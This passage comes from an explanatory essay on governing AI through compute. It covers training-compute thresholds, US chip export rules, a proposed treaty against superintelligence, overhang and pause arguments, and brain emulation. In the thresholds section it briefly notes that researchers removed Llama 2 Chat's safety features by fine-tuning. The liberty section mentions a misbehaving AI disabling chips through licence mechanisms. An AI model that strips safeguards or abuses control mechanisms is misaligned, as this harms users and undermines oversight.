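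The $0.1 million estimate is too low for an outsider. It covers one successful run and excludes failed attempts, staff and data. To match it, an outsider would also have to know the leading companies' unpublished methods and get their full benefit with 250 times less computing, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make doubtful. A cost of $1 million or more seems more likely. But thousands of organisations can afford that, and no law based on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require them to tell anyone about the run.

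Developers can also stay under a threshold without waiting for better algorithms. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when a model runs. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Fine-tuning can also remove safety features. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

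### One number, two jobs

The threshold also covers a growing number of large models, even as it misses more small ones. The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. In Epoch AI's median projection, about 30 notable models will have passed it by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from about 60, if investment stalls, to about 500, if it booms. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would delay this growth by roughly a year, but it would still cover more than 100 models by 2030. These counts exclude fine-tuned versions and models that developers keep secret.

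A regulator therefore has to keep raising the threshold to watch only the leading developers, or lower it to watch every model as capable as today's best. The lower threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by 2031 if algorithms improve threefold a year. Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, and most of them were far from dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". They still work as a simple first filter, as long as someone then checks what the models can do.

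### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold among the main laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about $19 million of H100 time at October 2026 rents. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change the threshold without going back to the full Parliament, which makes it easier to keep the threshold up to date with the technology.

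California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

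A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶ FLOP but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Dangerous abilities in a narrow field may take far less computing, so a single threshold for every kind of model makes little sense.

*Beyond Training* compares the laws that use training thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty on inference. A developer can make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, without changing the model's legal category.

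American export controls work differently, because they measure the hardware itself and apply whether the customer trains models or runs them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the Commerce Department, extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit is:

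12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. They could do the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind DeepSeek-R1 in five months, or run several thousand agents with an efficient open model. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres. Splitting the chips this way would make training awkward but would work well for inference. The rule therefore restrains the largest Chinese training runs much more than it restrains the use of finished models.

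The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

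The United States allows some direct chip sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government considers case by case whether to license chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The policy limits memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, which makes sense because inference depends heavily on memory. According to the Federal Register, sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

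For a while, American export rules also covered finished models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the unpublished parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it, and the November rule formally removed most of it, including the part on models. The United States therefore still controls exports of the machines that can run a leading model, but no longer has this control over the model itself, which is far easier to smuggle.

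### The strictest proposals

Some researchers think governments should stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, because it could kill everyone. They propose much tighter limits on chips. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They accept that "something would be lost", but would rather hamper a few interesting projects than find out by experiment how large a data centre must be to be dangerous.

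The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, has published a full draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
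| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed |

Under a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 would have been illegal to train, though people could keep using it. Sixteen H100s at 40% of peak speed would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 18 days, so someone could secretly break the monitoring rule. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take them five years, so the ban would be much harder to evade.

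The ban on research is proposed because better algorithms would make a fixed limit on training compute less effective. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's 10²⁶ after just over four years. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit and searching for smaller clusters, as Scher and Thiergart also note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict the work of the few thousand to tens of thousands of people who can advance the field. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, would remain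 legal.

Even this threshold may be too high if someone discovers a radically better method. The ban begins at Carlsmith's best guess for how much computing a brain does while growing up. If Byrnes is right about the brain's learning algorithm, someone who discovered it could train a human-level AI without exceeding that limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement wouldn't be robust to such a discovery.

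Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a specific limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while drafts by Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre would ban it above 10²⁷. The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand, a gap that algorithmic progress of threefold a year would close in about six years. Miotti would also ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s. The largest data centres of 2026 far exceed both speeds.

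### Enforcement, liberty and cost

An agreement like MIRI's can fail if inspectors don't find all the chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the analysis firm's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is equivalent to about a million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and cooling. They make up only 2% of the world's AI computing but are enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

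Small clusters can also train one model together over the internet, a method called distributed training. It is less efficient than using one big data centre, but companies and smaller groups keep improving it. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled group might disguise that traffic.

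The draft relies on several ways of finding chips: sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, informers and surprise inspections. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it was hiding nothing, including in military data centres. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Those inspectors could count missiles, but an AI model is a file of about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. An agreement that limits only training would come too late if a dangerous model already existed.

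Running such a model could take very little hardware. Sixteen H200s, which count as only 16 H100-equivalents, together have about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. That is enough for Kimi K3, so one of the best open models of 2026 already fits on a cluster that even the strictest treaty would not regulate. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, and that nobody will recognise the last safe moment to do so.

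The objection about liberty is partly about privacy. Sastry and colleagues warn that records of what people compute could expose personal lives and trade secrets, and that storing those records centrally would attract hackers. They also discuss chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a digital licence. A hacker, a hostile state or a misbehaving AI could use that mechanism to disable the owner's chips. Government control over large amounts of computing would also help an authoritarian leader, or companies that want to keep out competitors.

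Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers and the centralisation of data centres. They argue that the present course is worse, since whoever first controls a superintelligence might gain more power than any government has ever had. This is a strong argument for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who don't, the agreement means giving up some freedom now to prevent something that may never happen.

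The agreement would directly affect few individuals, because hardly anyone owns nine H100s, which cost at least $270,000. Most computing would be unaffected, since data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022. The cost to the industry would be huge, because much of its spending on chips and data centres depends on better models that the agreement would forbid. Even the milder American rule of November has been expensive. Companies have since delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

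Restrictions also give other countries a reason to make their own chips. China is still far behind, but if it succeeds, American officials will lose the narrow supply chain that makes their controls possible.

### Do chip rules expire?

The best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, even as any given ability gets cheaper to reach. Sastry and colleagues conclude that the most capable systems will probably still come from a few companies with enormous clusters, and that governments can regulate those companies through their chips as long as bigger training runs produce better models. Clusters this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

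This answer works well for dangers that come from being ahead, such as one company gaining military or political power over everyone else, but poorly for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. For example, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model exists elsewhere.

Running many copies of an AI also takes many chips. A million copies of an AI researcher or political campaigner would need hundreds of thousands of chips, even if each copy needs less than one. Chip rules could therefore still help against harms that grow with the number of copies. For example, they could slow a software intelligence explosion, or at least let officials see where one might start. They would do little about a harmful task that one copy can finish in a few hours.

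Chip rules can also give defenders time to prepare. At the rates in the threshold calculation, the cost of matching a $190 million training run falls to $1 million in about three and a half years. Defenders could use those years to repair software, stockpile vaccines or work out how to detect misuse. But the delay is that long only if nobody publishes or steals the finished model, and developers of open-weight models usually catch up in less than a year. Better protection against theft, or a rule about which models developers may publish, could extend the delay more than any change to the chip thresholds.

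Scher and colleagues doubt that time to prepare defences would be enough. Attackers may have the advantage in some fields, and even where defenders eventually gain it, there may be a dangerous period before everyone has installed the defences. They may be right about biology, but their argument is weaker for computer security, where a head start lets defenders repair flaws first.

New hardware could keep chip rules effective for longer. Engineers could build chips that report their location, or chips that communicate quickly with only a limited number of others. The second kind would be useful for inference but poor at training large models. Barnett would require tamper-proof location reporting and steer small buyers towards renting, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. None of this would affect chips already in use. Sales are growing so fast that these older chips will soon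 be a small share of the total, but a hidden cluster of them would still be as powerful as it is now.

Linking gaming cards together could also become a way around the rules. Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating consumer hardware, to protect privacy, but they see nothing fundamental that prevents people from training large models on it. If that became practical, they think governments would have to rely more on other kinds of regulation.

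### Rules that don't count computation

Some rules depend on what people do with AI. The EU AI Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring by governments, however little computing the system needs. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a data centre or a laptop. Such rules work best on hospitals, banks and employers, which officials can find and penalise. Sastry and colleagues think these rules aren't enough for the worst risks, because officials can't find every copy of a model, and a harmful design can spread far beyond the computer that produced it.

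A law can instead apply to companies above a certain size, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test. This would exempt universities and small firms even once they can afford 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would also exempt a small company with an unusually good algorithm, which may be the developer regulators most need to know about.

The most direct approach is to test what a model can do. A rule based on tests would cover a small model that is dangerous and exempt a large one that is harmless. But tests often miss important abilities, and a regulator has to know that a model exists before testing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust tests alone to trigger a pause in development, because there may be risks that nobody thought to test for. They would use test results to adjust the computing threshold over time. The two methods work fairly well together while dangerous models are large, because regulators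 can use the amount of computation to decide which models to test, then use the results to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

Liability, which makes developers pay for the harm they cause, needs no threshold. It gives a company a reason to be careful even about risks that officials haven't noticed. It fails when the harm is greater than the company could pay for, or when nobody can find the person responsible.

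Governments can also monitor AI companies directly. Barnett recommends requiring companies to report on capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps using resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Most of these measures would still work if a model needed only a few chips, as long as a known company was building it.

If anyone can run a dangerous model at home, most of the remaining controls are outside AI. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs materials and equipment, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer whether a person or an AI requested it. These checks protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen, but they don't get weaker when chips get cheaper.

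## Should developers, funders and governments speed up, slow down or prepare differently?

A government that can slow AI by controlling chips still has to decide whether it should. If chips keep getting cheaper during the delay, AI could advance more suddenly afterwards, so some people have argued that it is safer to build advanced AI soon. Others would slow the development of chips, or try to develop a different technology first.

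### The case for building AI early

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the company's plans for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, its term for AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman wrote, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that the safest course was to reach AGI soon and advance slowly from there. He argued that an early start would make a slow advance more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". On this view, Shulman and Sandberg's observation that early arrivals are softer becomes a reason to hurry, because if AGI arrives while chips are scarce, further progress has to wait for more of them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says a gradual change would let people learn from weaker systems and write regulations while mistakes still did fairly little harm.

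One weakness of this argument is that computing power depends on budgets as well as time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that developers in 2023 could still spend far more on computing than they did. If AGI had arrived in 2024, its makers could have raised money and multiplied their hardware quickly. The argument works better once spending has reached its limit and only cheaper chips can add computing power. With spending on AI chips and data centres approaching $1 trillion a year, that limit is probably closer than it was.

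Altman also worked to increase the supply of chips, first by raising money to manufacture them and then by renting them on a huge scale. In a later comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, its author says that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. The more chips there are in the world, the more copies of a new AI system can run. Chips already in use can still be an overhang, though OpenAI could argue otherwise, because a company can move them to a better model within days.

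Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument an excuse in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to their book. Altman's motives don't settle whether the argument is sound, but Yudkowsky and Soares also have a better objection. The hard part of AI safety is alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its designers want, and they think it takes many steps that researchers must do in order. Building each model as early as possible doesn't shorten that sequence.

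Events since 2023 count against the idea that a shortage of chips keeps progress slow. Chips were scarce for most of 2026, yet METR's time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as before. Progress might have been faster still with plenty of spare hardware. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute, but training compute has continued to grow about fivefold a year.

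### Would a pause cause a jump?

The overhang argument is also an argument against pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a pause on AI development during which hardware and algorithms continue to improve. When the pause ends, AI advances explosively, before society has had a chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until a dangerous model can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control it.

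A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post written in 2023, put numbers on a three-year pause. Hardware would improve 64-fold, algorithms another 64-fold, and budgets would double each year, so the first training run afterwards would be 32,000 times as large in effect. At the rates given earlier for chips, algorithms and spending, the jump would be smaller:

1.49³ × 3³ × 3.5³ ≈ 3.3 × 27 × 43 ≈ 3,800

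Cheaper chips contribute only a factor of 3.3. The rest comes from research and spending, and the post argues that a pause would slow both, because investors and researchers would have less reason to enter the field. If budgets stayed flat and algorithms made half their usual progress on a logarithmic scale, the jump would be 3.3 × 3^1.5 ≈ 17-fold, about as much as one ordinary year brings now. The commenters' best reply is that existing models already earn money. If a pause covered only the largest training runs, companies would still buy chips to serve customers and could keep improving their algorithms.

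There is little historical evidence that a stalled technology makes a large jump when progress resumes. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that stalled for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 somebody put one in a car, and the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it did not quite return to its old trend. A comment on the article suggests the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial example.

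That is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs would suggest, because governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely. A technology can also spread quickly without any ban, once the things it depends on are in place. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that the World Wide Web spread quickly because so many people already had computers and modems.

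How a pause ends probably matters more than how long it lasts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a jump happens only if the limit disappears suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then catch up. A government can reduce the danger by raising a ceiling on training compute in small steps instead of removing it on a fixed date. A tax or other policy that makes computing more expensive doesn't build up an overhang in the same way.

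Even if a pause leads to a real jump in capabilities afterwards, that jump has to be weighed against the time gained. Suppose the last stage before superintelligence would take two years without a pause, but only one year after a three-year pause. Society would gain three years with weaker systems and lose one of the two years in which researchers could study nearly superintelligent ones. The pause would do more harm than good only if the lost year were more valuable than the three extra ones.

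### How much delay is worth having?

Delay has a price even if it causes no jump, because about 170,000 people die every day and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once therefore beats never launching it if the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

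(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

In most of Bostrom's models, the best delay in deploying AGI is at most a few years, because people keep dying while safety research brings smaller and smaller gains. He advises moving quickly until AGI is possible, then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers learn fastest once they can test the real system.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), accepts that delay has costs but calls the omission of future people morally glaring. (Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction from causes other than AI. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk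 from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. A delay of a few years for safety research could easily meet that threshold if the risk is substantial to begin with, but a delay of several decades might not.

A late pause of the kind Bostrom recommends is also the hardest to keep. By then the developer has a working AGI and enough chips to run many thousands of copies, and its competitors may be months behind. Carlsmith doubts that competition makes restraint hopeless, and gives an example with two countries. If your rival is racing, you face a 50% chance of extinction if you get there first and 60% if you don't, so you race. If your rival holds back, the chance of extinction is 50% if you race and 10% if you also hold back. Holding back is then the better choice, unless you value winning too highly. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects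 the other to do, so a credible agreement is valuable.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but slowly and in the open.

### Slowing the hardware

Anyone worried about an overhang could try to slow the chips instead of hurrying the AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that faster hardware progress is probably bad for humanity as a whole. Grace summarised its reasons in a reading-group post, *Superintelligence 27*:

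- AI arrives sooner, so there is less time to prepare.
- Developers can rely on brute force, and may build a system they don't understand.
- A larger overhang leaves less time to react once AI starts to improve quickly, and makes it harder to limit how much hardware the AI can reach.
- Small projects have a better chance of building it first, and they may care less about safety.

Bostrom saw one possible advantage in a fast transition, since a single power might prevail and prevent later conflicts. He also acknowledged that cheap hardware had already brought benefits such as the internet, but suspected that existing computers were good enough for most further benefits of that kind. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace reports, thought people could have made the same mistake about machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s. Hardly anyone in the 1960s could have listed the benefits people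 would lose if Moore's law were slower.

The losses depend on which chips a government slows. Slowing all of them would hold back science, medicine and cheap phones. Limiting only AI chips would mostly hurt people who use AI, and might make phones and home computers cheaper, since data centres now take so much of the world's supply of memory chips.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the price of chips or to their number. Suppose that price-performance grew by 16% a year, the slow rate AI Impacts once used, instead of 49%. If spending and algorithms kept their present pace, the progress that now takes one year would take

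ln(3.5 × 1.49 × 3) ÷ ln(3.5 × 1.16 × 3) ≈ 1.1 years

If the computing used for training stopped growing altogether, and only algorithms improved, it would take

ln(3.5 × 1.49 × 3) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

Slowing Moore's law alone would delay AI progress only a little as long as companies can buy more chips. Capping the number of chips would delay it much more. Either delay would be longer if better algorithms depend on bigger computers.

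In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution against a late, sudden breakthrough, then asked, "And who would want to slow down Moore's law?" Such a breakthrough would follow years of disappointing AI, so few people would support precautions against a success that seemed unlikely.

AI has not been disappointing, and some people now want to slow hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on building data centres. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* proposes going further by shutting down the factories that make AI chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for limits on hardware because inspectors can verify them, and expresses doubt that anyone can verify limits on software. Such proposals are still far from becoming law, and chip production is growing quickly. But the political obstacle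 Sandberg described, a lack of visible danger, is weaker than it was.

### Could brain emulation come first?

Sandberg also suggested developing brain emulation before the missing AI software was developed. Researchers who could copy a brain closely enough wouldn't have to understand how it thinks, but they would need good scans, knowledge of how neurons behave and a lot of hardware. Governments could speed up the scanning and the neuroscience by funding them. If emulation arrived while hardware was still expensive, few copies would run, and Sandberg thought emulations might be easier to make safe than other AI.

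Bostrom was less sure. Emulations might inherit human values, but people aren't always kind, and an emulation might be accurate enough to do a person's job without preserving their character. Although people know how humans behave, they don't know how an edited emulation would. Emulations would probably then build other AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations might handle the second better than people would, since they could think faster and would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control.

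The most practical objection is that researchers working towards an emulation might discover how the brain learns, and someone could use the discovery to build a brain-like AI years before a complete emulation exists. Bostrom counted this as a likely harm. Sandberg thought it would be relatively good, because AI would arrive early, while hardware was still scarce. His reason no longer holds if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because tens of millions of chips could now run whatever learning algorithm the researchers found.

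In 2026, neuroscience holds brain emulation back more than hardware does. One emulation would take the memory of about 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, so the world's AI chips could hold between 1,250 and 5,000 emulations. But nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain to load into those chips. The FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Sandberg warned that emulation could stall at this point.

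Emulation is therefore very unlikely to come before other human-level AI unless governments stop AI development for a long time or AI transforms brain research. A long halt would strengthen the case for emulation. Carlsmith notes that people who despair of aligning AI directly would use a halt to enhance human abilities, and emulation could be one way to do that.

### What to do now and what can wait

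Grace argued in 2015 that knowing when human-level hardware would arrive should change what people do. Grace expected 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to cost $100 an hour by 2027, but it now costs about $2,740 an hour and looks likely to reach $100 around 2035. A good plan should therefore still work if the predicted date is wrong by eight years.

Forecasts of AI itself are just as uncertain. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, gave a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months. Ord wants different people to prepare for different dates. Preparing for an early date is more neglected, and society would be least ready if AI came then, but if everyone does it, nobody will start projects that take ten years. For example, building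 a European alternative to American AI might be extremely important if there are ten years left, though it would be pointless if there are only two.

If the hardware is already sufficient, the urgent work is on AI systems that exist or could exist soon. Developers need to test their models, protect them from theft and decide in advance what evidence would make them stop. Governments need people who can understand the test results and the legal power to act on them within days. Schemes that pay out automatically when wages fall are also worth setting up early, because employers may stop hiring before a legislature can agree on one.

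If the hardware is a decade away, some preparation can wait. Detailed rules for a particular kind of AI may be out of date before they apply, and Bostrom's models suggest that safety research becomes more productive once the real system is available. Work that can't be rushed should still start early, including training researchers, building trust between rival governments and inventing ways to verify agreements. In Ord's Cold War example, the United States and the Soviet Union eventually came up with the idea of sawing bombers in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks destroying matched numbers of chips could work the same way, but somebody has to think of such ideas before a crisis.

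Preparing too early wastes some money, but the harm from preparing too late may be irreversible. Restrictions are riskier to introduce early because, as Bostrom warns, people will decide that a premature pause was pointless and refuse the next one. This favours starting now to build the means to slow AI down, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", and waiting to use them until tests of the models give a reason to.

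### Choices under three estimates of the brain

The table assumes that human-level AI needs about as much computing as a brain. The cost of learning is what it would cost, at October 2026 rental prices, to do as much computing as a brain does while growing up.

| | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²¹ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs under $100 an hour | Already | About 2035 | About 2052 |
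| Minds that OpenAI's chips of late 2025 could run | 1.7 million | 1,700 | 2 |
| Cost of one lifetime of learning | $1.9 million | $1.9 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Hurry AI to avoid an overhang? | No, the overhang exists | Strongest case, but safety work loses time | No, training costs too much |
| Cap the number of AI chips? | Yes, to limit copies | Yes, it could delay the first system | Can wait |
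| Fund brain scanning so that emulation comes first? | No, too slow | Only with a long halt in other AI | Perhaps, there is time |
| Main focus of safety work | Current models and emergencies | Current models and ten-year projects | Basic research and training people |
| Test leading models and report the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Develop ways to verify limits on chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan to lift any pause in steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
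| Prepare income support that starts automatically | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last four choices apply in every column because their burdens are small compared with the harm they could prevent, and none requires knowing how much computing a brain does.

The right-hand column deserves less weight than the other two, even from someone who believes the brain does 10²¹ FLOP/s. By Epoch AI's count of digital workers, GPT-5 did a person's hour of work on some tasks with the equivalent of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the brain uses twenty million times as much, developers have already found a way to do part of its work with far less computation, and may find one for the rest long before 2052. A government that relaxed because of a high estimate of the brain's computation would be overlooking the abilities of the latest models, which are a better guide to how much time is left.
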